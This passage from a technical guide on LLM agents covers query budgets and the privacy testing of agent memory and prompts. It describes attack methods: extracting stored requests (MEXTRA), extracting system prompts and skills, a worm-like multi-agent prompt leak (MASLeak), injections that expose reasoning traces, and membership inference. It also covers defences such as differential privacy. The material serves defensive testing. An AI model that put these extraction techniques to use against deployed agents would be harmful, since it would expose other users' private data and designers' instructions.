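| DeepCoder-MT (10 queries) | None | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| | Full budget | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| | BudgetMix | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| FrozenLake (70 queries) | None | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| | Full budget | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| | BudgetMix | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |

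Ordinary training adds about 11 points on both tasks with the full query budget, but with a quarter of that budget the trained agent does worse than the untrained one. A tight budget makes some tasks impossible for any agent, but Zhu and colleagues calculated the resulting limit on performance and found that the trained agent showed no clear advantage even where that limit left plenty of room for improvement.

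The researchers' next experiment suggests why. They gave the trained and untrained models identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes queries. An evaluation with a high query limit would therefore favour the trained model, while a product with a low one might do better with the untrained model.

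BudgetMix avoided most of this problem. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, it beat full-budget training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters, and it did no worse at the full budget.

### Telling the agent how many queries remain

An agent that knows it has two queries left can submit its best answer instead of opening another search. Zhu and colleagues put the total and remaining budget in the prompt throughout BudgetMix training and in all their budget tests. The agent trained only at the full budget also saw these numbers in the tests, but it still did worse than the untrained model when the budget was tight. Telling an agent its budget doesn't guarantee that it will plan accordingly, and training with different budgets seems to matter more. Zhu and colleagues did not run the agents without the numbers,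 so their results don't measure how much the information helped.

A countdown of remaining queries is easy to add, and a developer can test it by running the same tasks with and without it. The test should include a low cap, because a countdown from 50 is unlikely to change the behavior of an agent that normally finishes in ten queries.

### When a higher cap changes little

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 1,502 tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop described earlier, and doubled the usual cap of 15 queries to 30. An agent that buys nothing gets a reward of 0. They counted a run as looping if the agent alternated between two actions at least twice.

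| Model | Cap | Queries used | Runs with a loop | Runs with a purchase | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 6.63 | 8.9% | 76.0% | 0.509 |
| | 30 | 9.80 | 9.5% | 78.0% | 0.517 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 10.89 | 36.3% | 41.0% | 0.250 |
| | 30 | 19.43 | 53.3% | 46.9% | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 7.01 | 29.4% | 51.5% | 0.293 |
| | 30 | 11.28 | 30.0% | 52.8% | 0.297 |

All three rewards rose, but the extra queries helped little. GPT-OSS-20B used 8.54 more queries per task, and the share of its runs that ended in a purchase rose by 5.9 percentage points, or about 145 extra queries for each additional purchase. The two Qwen models used about 160 and 330. Some of the purchases were of the wrong product. More than half of GPT-OSS-20B's runs now contained a loop, though longer runs also have more chances to include one.

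Some runs ended without a purchase before reaching the cap, and a higher cap can't help those. At a cap of 15, the larger Qwen model bought nothing in 48.5% of its runs. If all of those runs had used 15 queries, they alone would have brought its average across all runs to 7.3, but the actual average was 7.01 with the successful runs included.

Luo and colleagues also found evidence that the models often had the information they needed. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which of two products on the page would lead to the higher reward. In 40% to 44% of the WebShop decisions they examined, the classifier picked the better product while the model picked the worse one. Showing an agent more pages is unlikely to help much if it fails to use what it has already seen. When the researchers adjusted the larger Qwen model's internal activity in favour of the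 better product, its reward on 454 tasks rose from 0.358 to 0.452, a far bigger gain than from doubling the cap on the full set.

A long run also fills the context with old pages and failed attempts. Liao and colleagues tested a related problem by pasting about ten memory notes into the context at every step instead of selecting the relevant ones. Completion on new layouts fell from 97.86% to 81.79%, and the agent used 16.3 queries per game instead of 11.4. Completion was even lower with six notes, at 79.29%, so the notes' irrelevance probably did more harm than their length. Old observations may do similar harm, but this experiment did not vary them.

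### Why long runs and low scores go together

In *SceneActBench*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild and animate 3D scenes from pictures, with a limit of 30 to 80 steps depending on the task. They tested eleven configurations of recent commercial models, and those that used a larger share of their step budget tended to have lower overall scores (rank correlation −0.68).

It would be a mistake to conclude that the extra steps lowered the scores. An agent that succeeds can stop, while one that is failing often keeps trying until it reaches the cap, so failure can cause long runs even if every query is harmless or useful. The results for the memoryless baselines in Liao and colleagues' main ALFWorld experiments show how strong this effect can be. The older GPT-4o-mini completed 28.57% of familiar games and used 25.9 queries on average. Qwen3-32B completed 79.72% and used 16.9.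 Assume that every failed game ran to the cap of 30. Then the average is

queries used = (share completed × length of a successful game) + (share failed × 30).

Solving this for each model gives about 15.5 queries per game won with GPT-4o-mini and 13.5 with Qwen3-32B. The models differ by an average of nine queries across all games but by only two in the games they won, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of games they lost.

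The pattern reverses when failing agents tend to give up. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, Liao and colleagues report that one memory system used 5.2 steps per task and succeeded in 8.3% of tasks, while MemCo used 9.6 steps and succeeded in 30.5%. In the tests by Xi and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B used the fewest rounds of any model and solved 9.8% of tasks, while the version without extended reasoning solved 14.0%.

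Zhao and colleagues call their correlation descriptive, not causal. They didn't check whether failing runs lasted longer, and differences between the models could also explain the correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its budget and scored 48.9, while GPT 5.4 at its medium setting used 32.8% and scored 48.7. To learn whether queries help or harm, a tester has to change the query cap while keeping the model and tasks the same, as in the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments. Completion or reward rose every time in those experiments, if only slightly.

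A higher cap rarely lowers completion in a game like ALFWorld, because the game ends as soon as the agent succeeds and later queries can't undo a success. An agent that doesn't know its cap will also behave the same way in its first ten queries whether the cap is 10 or 50, apart from chance. Extra queries can do harm when the agent decides when to stop and only its final answer or final scene counts, because it can then spoil work that was already right.

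### Stopping rules and cost

Many runs end before reaching the cap. The best models in Xi and colleagues' tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used 20 to 30 of the 100 rounds allowed. In searches with vague or partly wrong clues, the most common cause of failure was too little exploration, at 35.2%, with agents ending the search too soon. A higher cap would not help these runs. Asking the agent to check its answer once before it stops might help, and the WebArena results suggest that one or two checks are safer than many. The check should compare the answer with each requirement in the request. For example, one agent that Shen and colleagues trained had to find a code repository from 2022. It noted that the one it had found was from 2021 but submitted it anyway.

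Ordinary code can detect repetition in agents that go on too long. Reflexion used an early rule of this kind, which ended an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response. A rule based on the action alone would be too strict, because a programming agent may run the same test command after each of ten edits and get a different, useful result each time. The code can also count the queries since the last new observation and interrupt the agent when the count gets too high.

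The developer also has to decide what the agent does when it reaches the query limit. On WebShop, an agent should always buy something before its queries run out, since a partial match earns a partial reward and failing to buy earns zero. A real customer would usually prefer to see the best candidates and decide, so an agent on a live site should use its last step to report what it has found.

Cost rises faster than the number of queries if the program sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose the instructions and request take up c tokens and each query adds s tokens to the history. Over n model calls, the model reads

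n × c + s × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With c = 2,000 and s = 500, ten calls come to 42,500 tokens and fifty calls to 712,500, so five times as many queries cost almost 17 times as much to read. Trimming the history slows this growth. Shen and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations, along with a list of all past actions, but an agent set up this way may have to reopen a page that it saw earlier.

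### Finding a suitable cap

The first step is to run the agent on a representative set of tasks with a cap well above what they should need. The tester should log every query, whether it returned a new observation, the query at which the task was complete, and whether the run ended because the task succeeded, the agent stopped, or the agent reached the cap. If the agent doesn't know its budget and the environment ends the run at success, these runs give the success rate at every cap up to the one used. For example, a task completed at query 18 counts as a success for any cap of 18 or more and as a failure for any lower cap. If the agent sees its remaining budget, or can change a finished answer, the tester needs separate runs at each cap.

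The next step is to plot completion against the cap and find where the curve flattens. Three caps are too few to locate that point. In Liao and colleagues' figures, MemCo's curve levels off somewhere between 10 and 30 queries, and the bend may come well before 30, since its average game takes under ten. It also helps to plot how much extra usage each additional success requires, as in the ALFWorld calculation above, because a curve can look nearly flat while the last few successes still require little. Detecting small differences takes many tasks. At a completion rate of 96%, the standard error on 300 independent tasks is 1.1 percentage points, so a rise of 0.33 points can't justify a higher cap.

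A flat curve can still hide a problem that more queries won't fix, so the last step is to read the transcripts of the runs that ended at the query cap.

| What the agent was doing at the cap | What to change |
|---|---|
| Still getting new, relevant observations | Raise the cap, or give the agent better memory |
| Repeating actions and getting the same results | Add a loop rule, or make error messages more informative |
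| Checking or revising work that was already right | Limit the number of checks |
| Looking for something it had no means of reaching | Add the missing tool, or have the agent ask the user |

If most of these runs belong in the first row, the cap is too low even if the curve has begun to bend. If few do, the cap can stay near the bend, which also limits how much text from strangers the agent reads. The measurement should be repeated whenever the model or its memory changes. On the familiar ALFWorld layouts, the baseline scored 12 points lower with a cap of 30 than with a cap of 50, while the same model with MemCo's notes scored almost the same under both caps.

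## Testing whether a user can extract examples and memory

A memory of past tasks reduces the number of queries an agent has to make, but if those tasks came from other people, every retrieval puts someone else's data into the current user's context. The user can't read that context directly and sees only what comes back from their requests, such as an answer, a search or the output of a program. The test measures how much of the hidden material a user can extract this way.

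### Getting an agent to hand over past requests

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack on agents that save past requests and reuse them as examples. It targets EHRAgent, which answers questions about electronic health records by writing and running code, and RAP, which shops online. When a new request arrives, a program compares it with every stored request and puts the k most similar ones into the context along with their solutions. A stored request can itself be sensitive, for instance if a doctor asked about a named patient's prescriptions.

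The attacker sends a request unrelated to patients or products, asking for the examples in the agent's context in a form the agent normally produces. An agent that writes code can return them as the result of a program, while a shopping agent can type them into a search box. The retrieval program doesn't check whether a request is genuine, so it supplies the k records closest to the request as usual. Wording the attack differently may retrieve different records.

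The output format matters more for some agents than for others. A simpler baseline attack came closer to matching MEXTRA on EHRAgent, whose code can return free text, than on RAP, whose output is more restricted.

With 200 requests in memory, 30 attack prompts extracted 50 distinct requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time, so the 30 prompts filled 30 × 4 = 120 retrieval slots. The study's measure of efficiency is

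distinct requests extracted / (attack prompts × k) = 50/120 = 0.42.

RAP retrieves three records at a time, so 30 prompts retrieve 90 records. The attacker extracted 26 different records, which gives 26/90 = 0.29. The rest were repeats or records that the agent didn't reveal. The attacker could run each prompt up to three times, so there may have been as many as 90 attempts.

### What changes the yield

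The table shows how many stored requests a fixed number of prompts extracted from EHRAgent as its memory grew. For comparison, the last column gives the expected number of distinct records if each prompt retrieved four at random and the agent revealed them all. For a memory of N records and n prompts that each retrieve k records (here k = 4), that number is N × [1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ].

| Requests in memory | Extracted | Share of memory | Expected from random retrieval |
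|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 62% | 46 |
| 100 | 43 | 43% | 71 |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 91 |
| 300 | 51 | 17% | 99 |
| 400 | 58 | 15% | 104 |
| 500 | 59 | 12% | 107 |

Thirty prompts extracted fewer than twice as many requests from a memory ten times larger. As the memory grows, 30 prompts are therefore less likely to expose any one patient's stored record, although they expose more people in total.

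The yield also rises with k and with the number of prompts. Under random retrieval from 200 records, raising k from one to four would increase the expected yield of 30 prompts from 28 records to 91. Doubling the prompts to 60 would then increase it only to 140, because more of the retrieved records would be repeats. A designer can often keep k small, since a single well-matched example was enough for the large gain in the AppWorld experiments.

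The retrieval rule also made a large difference. EHRAgent leaked 50 requests when it compared texts by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. It leaked only 19 to 27 when it compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This is probably because attack prompts have similar meanings, so embeddings keep matching them to the same few records, while edit distance also depends on their length and wording. Embeddings are still a weak defence, because an attacker could vary the subject of the prompts as well.

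MEXTRA assumes that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate one, the same attack returns only the attacker's own past requests, so the first thing to check is whether memories are separate. Separation doesn't protect against every attacker, though. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a malicious tool that extracts a user's memory without crossing the boundary between users.

### Instructions and skills

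Users can also try to extract the system prompt, which holds the designer's instructions. In late 2024, Nie, Wang and colleagues automated this in *PrivAgent* by training one language model to write attack prompts for another. They rewarded the attacking model based on how closely the target model's reply matched the hidden text. They reported a 100% success rate on real applications from OpenAI's GPT Store.

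In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported extracting instructions from all 41 commercial models they tried. Their attacking agent chooses among 28 hand-designed strategies, favouring those that have worked on the target and those it has rarely tried. A single request for the model to describe its own instructions worked on 33 models, and the other eight required longer conversations.

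But the researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. They usually couldn't see the true prompt to check for a match. Only 2% of the results, from a single model, Grok, were verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. The researchers tested the models through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, rather than inside finished products. A model accessed this way may have few or no hidden instructions, and it would still pass the test if it described its training consistently. Consistent answers can also be false. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

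The stronger evidence comes from prompts whose text the researchers knew. Their reconstruction of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the version its developer published. For Gemini CLI, a programming agent whose prompt is in its public source code, the similarity was 0.87. In a controlled test on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. A defence that described the attack strategies in detail lowered the average to 0.587. For Claude, the simple instruction raised the score from 0.600 to 0.616.

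More attempts did not help an attacker who kept asking in the same way. On Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests scored about 0.80 with either three or ten attempts. The adaptive agent scored lower than plain requests with three attempts (0.756) but higher with ten (0.889).

Many agents now also load skills, which are packages of instructions for a type of task that may include templates, scripts and worked examples. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 120 attack prompts by combining ten basic requests with 12 ways of presenting them, and found that commercial agents often revealed their skills easily. Defences that screened requests, strengthened the agent's instructions and filtered its replies reduced the leakage substantially, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of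 success, the probability of at least one success in 120 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Designers should therefore keep passwords and customer data out of instructions and skills.

### Applications with several agents

Some applications pass a task along a series of agents and show the user only the last one's output. To extract the first agent's instructions, an attacker needs them to survive every later step. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *MASLeak*, a paper from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, express the chance of success as a product:

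P(extraction) = P(attack reaches the agent) × P(agent leaks, once reached) × P(leak survives to the final output).

If each factor were 90%, the attack would succeed 73% of the time. The attack works like a computer worm. Each agent adds its own instructions to a structured block of text, then copies the block and the attack into its output for the next agent.

The attack was tested on 810 synthetic applications in software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents, and needed an average of 8.7 queries per application. The paper's main result is an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions, but its detailed results distinguish similarity to the true text from exact recovery, where the full text appears apart from punctuation.

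| Model | System prompts: similarity | System prompts: exact | Task instructions: similarity | Task instructions: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 72.4% | 0.890 | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.728 | 57.3% | 0.760 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.775 | 59.7% | 0.727 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.723 | 52.3% | 0.846 | 66.5% |

The 87% equals the average of GPT-4o's two similarity scores. Averaged over the four models, exact recovery was 60% for system prompts and 68% for task instructions. That is still a serious leak. Guessing can't explain it, because a model given only a description of each application's task reached a similarity of 0.21 for system prompts and never recovered one exactly.

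These models all date from 2024, and the attack assumes a fixed route between agents rather than one that a manager agent decides as it goes. ReAct made little difference. Agents with it scored 0.771 on a combined measure of extraction, compared with 0.743 for standard agents, and exact recovery of system prompts stayed at 62%.

The attack also worked on ten public applications built with CrewAI, a multi-agent framework, and on ten that recruited experts built on the commercial platform Coze. It recovered 63% of system prompts exactly in the CrewAI applications and 62% in the Coze ones. Adding warnings or similar protections to every agent's prompt lowered the combined score from 0.743 to between 0.454 and 0.498. Having agents summarize long messages before passing them on cut exact recovery of task instructions from 72.7% to 43.2%, but summaries can remove details that the next agent needs.

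### Private data in reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some applications show this trace to the user. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave open models invented personal profiles and asked whether the models should share a detail, such as age, in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model.

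Hiding the trace helps only partly. On average, 5.55% of answers contained stray reasoning, because the models sometimes resumed reasoning after they had begun to answer. A simple injected instruction to repeat their reasoning also revealed, in 24.7% of cases, at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had not.

Forcing three of the models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 raised the privacy scores of their answers by about 10 points, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces containing private data by about 12 points. Replacing the private data in the trace before the model answered improved the privacy of answers by 3 points on average and made them 8 points less useful.

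Later studies disagree about whether reasoning makes the answer itself safer. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), which studies agents that combine facts from several tools into a sensitive conclusion, turning on reasoning in four models lowered the share of answers that leaked from 89.4% to 81.4%. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of agents talking to other agents, found that most of the Qwen models it compared leaked more in their reasoning versions. The models that shared more of what a task required also tended to leak more, so a low leakage score may simply mean that an agent says little.

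Testers should score the trace separately from the answer. GLM-5.1, one of the newer models in the tool study, leaked in 82.7% of its answers and 89.8% of its traces, and some conclusions appeared only in the trace.

### Detecting a record without reading it

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a copy of a record tries to find out whether the agent has it too. If a clinic's agent uses examples from patients with one disease, finding someone's record among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

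Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, showed that an attacker could do this from the model's text alone, without seeing the probabilities behind it. They studied prompts with fixed exemplars and tried four attacks:

- checking whether the model labels the record correctly
- asking whether it has seen the record before
- giving it the first three words and measuring how closely its continuation matches the rest
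- repeatedly presenting the record with a wrong label and counting how many repetitions it takes before the model agrees

The last one works even if the application allows only answers from a fixed list. On two datasets, its accuracy advantage against LLaMA was more than 95%, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. By the usual definition of advantage, 2 × accuracy − 1, this means an accuracy of more than 97.5%. Against GPT-3.5, the advantage on another dataset was more than 60%. The number and order of exemplars also affected the results.

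Retrieval makes the attacker's task easier. If an agent picks the most similar record as its exemplar, asking about the target record is likely to retrieve it. With one exemplar picked at random from 11,000 records, the target would be in the context only once in 11,000 requests on average. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) built two attacks that exploit similarity-based retrieval in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*.

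In one, the attacker takes a document and a question whose answer they know, and sends the question with only the beginning of the document. If the agent answers correctly before it has received the relevant passage, it probably retrieved the full document from its own store. The attacker repeats this with longer and longer beginnings and computes

score = Σ (similarity of the agent's answer to the true answer) / i,

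where i is the number of words sent. Dividing by i gives early correct answers the most weight. Suppose the attacker sends one, two, three and then four words. An agent whose answers have a similarity of 0.9 every time scores 0.9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 1.88. An agent that scores 0 until the fourth word and 0.9 then gets 0.9/4 = 0.23.

The other attack uses a second model on the attacker's computer to estimate how confidently the target model predicts the document's words. The table gives results for news articles and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, when the attacker had only a paraphrase of each article. AUC is the chance that the attack rates a record in the store as more likely to be there than a record outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

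| Attack | AUC | Stored records detected, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the text (Wen and colleagues) | 0.619 | 6.6% |
| Repeating a wrong answer (Wen and colleagues) | 0.743 | 9.1% |
| Reading the model's probabilities | 0.880 | 26.6% |
| Second model | 0.893 | 16.6% |
| Incomplete documents | 0.887 | 26.5% |

The second model has the highest AUC, but sending incomplete documents detects more records when false alarms must be rare. It also does about as well as reading the probabilities, which an ordinary user usually can't see. However, it can require up to one request for each word of the document. Using only the first 10% of the beginnings, it still detected 19.7% of stored records.

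Kulkarni and colleagues tested only small models with a single exemplar. This attack was weaker on a 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma. When the attacker had the exact text, the older attacks almost always did better than the new ones. Combining answers from several prompts with different exemplars cut detection rates by up to a factor of five in most cases.

The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how many of the people the attacker checks have records in the store. If the test detects 26.5% of stored records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a positive result is right 96% of the time when half of those people have records in the store, but only 21% of the time when one in a hundred does.

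### Scoring the test

The tester should fill the memory with invented records, which contain no real person's data and make every leak easy to verify. Canary audits, covered in the next section, extend this idea by planting unique markers. The tester then attacks from an ordinary user's account and checks everything that user can see, including search terms, program output and any visible reasoning. The results fall into three categories, which the tester should score separately.

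| Result | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | Distinct records that appear in full | The number of records in the store |
| Partial recovery | Private details revealed, or similarity to the original | What someone could guess from the agent's public description |
| Detection | Stored records correctly identified | The rate of false alarms on similar records outside the store |

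Exact matching is easy to automate but misses paraphrases and translations. Similarity scores catch many of these, though they can be misleading about privacy. Suppose the memory contains the question "What dose of warfarin did Anna Berg receive on 3 May?" A reply that repeats the question without her name is very similar to the original but doesn't identify her. The reply "Anna Berg, warfarin" is less similar but reveals her name and medication. For personal records, the tester should list the private details in each record beforehand and count how many the replies reveal. Similarity is more useful for instructions and skills, since a good paraphrase may be enough to copy them. The MASLeak study tested this by rebuilding applications from the extracted text. With GPT-4o, another model rated the copies' work at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the originals.

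The report on the test should include the number of attack prompts, the number of runs for each, the size of the store and the value of k. A result such as "50 requests extracted" means little without them. An agent may still be vulnerable even if every attack in the test fails. If 120 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. Variations on a few prompts aren't fully independent, so 120 of them provide weaker evidence.

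## Protecting private examples and auditing the protection

An agent can't reveal a record that never enters its context, so the safest protection is to leave private records out. Designers include them to make the agent more accurate, but the gain is sometimes negligible, so it is worth measuring first. In *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), giving models 20 exemplars for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly improved accuracy. In the AppWorld experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the best-matched exemplar added 29 points, while a fixed, hand-written exemplar, which needs nobody's real data, added 13.

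Deleting names from the records offers less protection because, as Choi and colleagues note, the remaining details can often be combined to identify someone. Paraphrasing the records probably isn't enough either. The attacks by Kulkarni and colleagues detected stored articles when the attacker had only a paraphrase, so an attacker with the original text could probably detect a stored paraphrase.

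### Synthetic examples and separate memories

A designer can also replace the private records with invented ones that teach the same task. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) describes how Tang and colleagues do this. A program splits the private records into groups, and the model writes a new example one token at a time. For each token, the program combines the model's predictions from all the groups and adds noise, so no single record has much influence on the choice. The program considers only tokens that have a high probability given the instructions alone, which should exclude most surnames and account numbers. The agent can then use the new examples for any number of requests without further risk to the original records.

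*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and about 30,000 private records. Synthetic examples raised accuracy from 61.4% to 84.9% when the model sorted news articles, but lowered it from 76.5% to 62.1% when the model sorted questions by type. The method also treats each record's label as public. If a clinic labels its records by diagnosis, the label may be the information it needs to protect.

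When a memory only has to help the user it came from, the designer can give each user a separate memory. *Isolated but Exposed* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 all do this. Even with separate memories, a malicious tool in that study extracted 80% of a user's records from agents based on GPT-5-mini when it could act without limit, and 47% when the user triggered it only 20 times. Separation also rules out uses that depend on other people's records, such as a support agent that learns from earlier customers' cases.

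### Instructions and output checks

If private records have to stay in a shared context, the simplest defence is an instruction not to reveal them, but it is also the weakest. Zheng and colleagues found that such an instruction barely reduced the extraction of system prompts. Choi and colleagues used stronger wording from the winning teams in a 2024 competition on protecting secrets in prompts, but ordinary prompt injection could still get past it.

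They then had GPT-5 compare each answer with the private examples and replace the answer with "None" if it found a leak. This stopped ordinary injection on all three models they tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4.1).

However, this kind of check looks for private text in the answer, and an answer can reveal private information without containing any such text. Suppose an attacker words a request so that the agent answers 1 if a certain patient's record is in its context and 0 if it isn't. The checker finds no private text in a single digit. A checker that blocked the answer only when the record was present would be no better, because the attacker could infer the record's presence from the block.

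Letting the checker see the request as well helps only in some cases. In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested a defence in which a second model looks for requests that try to expose private data. In a system that writes free text, the defence lowered the AUC of a direct question about a record from 1.00 to 0.50, no better than guessing. When they asked instead whether the context held anything similar in meaning, the AUC was still 1.00. In systems that choose from a list of labels, the AUC never fell below 0.97.

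### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It limits how much any single record can affect the output, whatever the user asks. A randomised system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two stores D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If an attacker initially thinks a record has a 50% chance of being in the store, and δ is negligible, one output can raise their confidence to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 73% for ε = 1, 98% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Researchers often report results for ε = 4 or 8, which in the worst case let an attacker become almost certain.

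The guarantee covers each record rather than each person, so if a patient's five visits are stored as separate records, the ε for that patient is five times as large.

### Voting with noise

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, applied this guarantee to exemplars. For questions with a fixed list of answers, they used a method called Report-Noisy-Max:

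1. Split the private records into m groups, with no record in more than one group.
2. Have the model answer the question once per group, using only that group's records.
3. Count the votes for each answer.
4. Add random noise to each count, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
5. Release the answer with the highest noisy count and keep the counts secret.

Replacing one record can change only one group's vote, so the noise only has to hide a difference of one vote. For a single question, Wu and colleagues' formula is σ = 2√ln(1.25/δ) / ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 6.9.

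In one example, 20 records form ten groups of two, and one group contains a canary. An attacker asks a question that makes the model answer "yes" when given the group with the canary and "no" when given any other group.

| Canary | Votes for "no" | Votes for "yes" | Chance that "yes" wins after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 10 | 0 | 15% |
| Present | 9 | 1 | 20% |

A "yes" is 1.35 times as likely with the canary as without it, well under the limit of e¹ (about 2.7), so the attacker learns very little from one answer.

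The same noise can also give honest users wrong answers. If eight groups give the right answer to an ordinary question and two give the same wrong one, the wrong answer wins 27% of the time. With 100 groups split in the same proportion, it would almost never win, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of groups. But each question would then take 100 model calls.

Repeated questions require even more noise, since an attacker can average it out across the answers. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), which extends these methods to examples chosen by similarity, gives a formula in which σ grows with the square root of the number of answers. To cover 100 answers with a single ε, the program needs ten times as much noise as for one, which would drown out ten votes. The limit must also apply to all users combined, because attackers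 can open several accounts and pool their answers.

A large store makes this easier if the program picks records at random. Wu and colleagues set their noise to cover 10,000 questions on a store of 8,000 records. Each question used about 40 records, so each record was used in roughly one question in 200. At ε = 3, an early GPT-3 model sorted news articles with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the same voting without noise. An agent that retrieves records by similarity can't rely on this, because asking about a record tends to retrieve it.

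### Free text

Voting doesn't work for whole sentences, since the model will rarely write the same one for two groups. Wu and colleagues addressed this with Embedding-Space Aggregation. The model writes one reply per group, and a second model turns each reply into an embedding. The program averages the embeddings and adds noise. The language model then writes several candidate replies without any private records, and the program releases the candidate whose embedding is closest to the noisy average.

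The user therefore never receives a sentence that the model wrote while looking at private data. Only the choice between candidates depends on the records, and a choice among ten carries at most 3.3 bits. The reply can't be better than the best candidate, though, and the model wrote all the candidates without the examples that were supposed to help it. In Wu and colleagues' tests on questions about documents, the replies scored 38 at ε = 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. An ordinary prompt with one example scored 51, and a prompt with none scored 19. Removing the noise hardly changed the private score, so the loss came from the method itself.

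They raised the score on the same test to 60 by counting the words that appeared in many groups' replies, privately choosing the most common ones, and having the model write a reply around them.

### Using probabilities instead of votes

Voting discards each group's confidence, so a group that assigns an answer 51% probability counts as much as one that assigns it 99%. *Private PoEtry* keeps this information by treating each private example as a separate expert and multiplying the experts' probabilities, a method known as a product of experts.

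The model answers the question once per example and returns the logarithm of the probability it gives each possible answer. The program limits each logarithm to the range from −γ to 0, so that no example can count for too much, and adds them up across the examples. It then picks an answer at random, with

P(answer) ∝ exp(ε × sum for that answer / 2γ).

Romijnders and colleagues set γ to 2. Suppose one example gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. With ε = 4, the multiplier ε/(2γ) equals 1, so the program picks A with probability 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. With ε = 1, it picks A only 58% of the time. Eight examples that each give A a probability of 0.65 and B 0.35 would raise these figures to 99% and 78%.

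The paper's formal definition sets logarithms below −γ to 0, which would treat a very unlikely answer as certain. Implementations should raise them to −γ instead.

The table shows accuracy with the small open model Qwen3-4B, using ε = 4 for the private methods.

| Method | Private examples | News articles | Encyclopedia entries | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
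| Report-Noisy-Max | 8 | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Product of experts | 8 | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary prompt, no privacy | 8 | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| Report-Noisy-Max | 25 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 25 | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary prompt, no privacy | 25 | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

With eight examples, the product of experts comes within three points of the unprotected prompt, while Report-Noisy-Max does worse than a prompt with no examples on two of the tasks. The paper's headline gain of 30 points over earlier methods applies to example sets this small. With 25 examples, the two methods differ by only about two points. They take about the same time to run, but the product of experts needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

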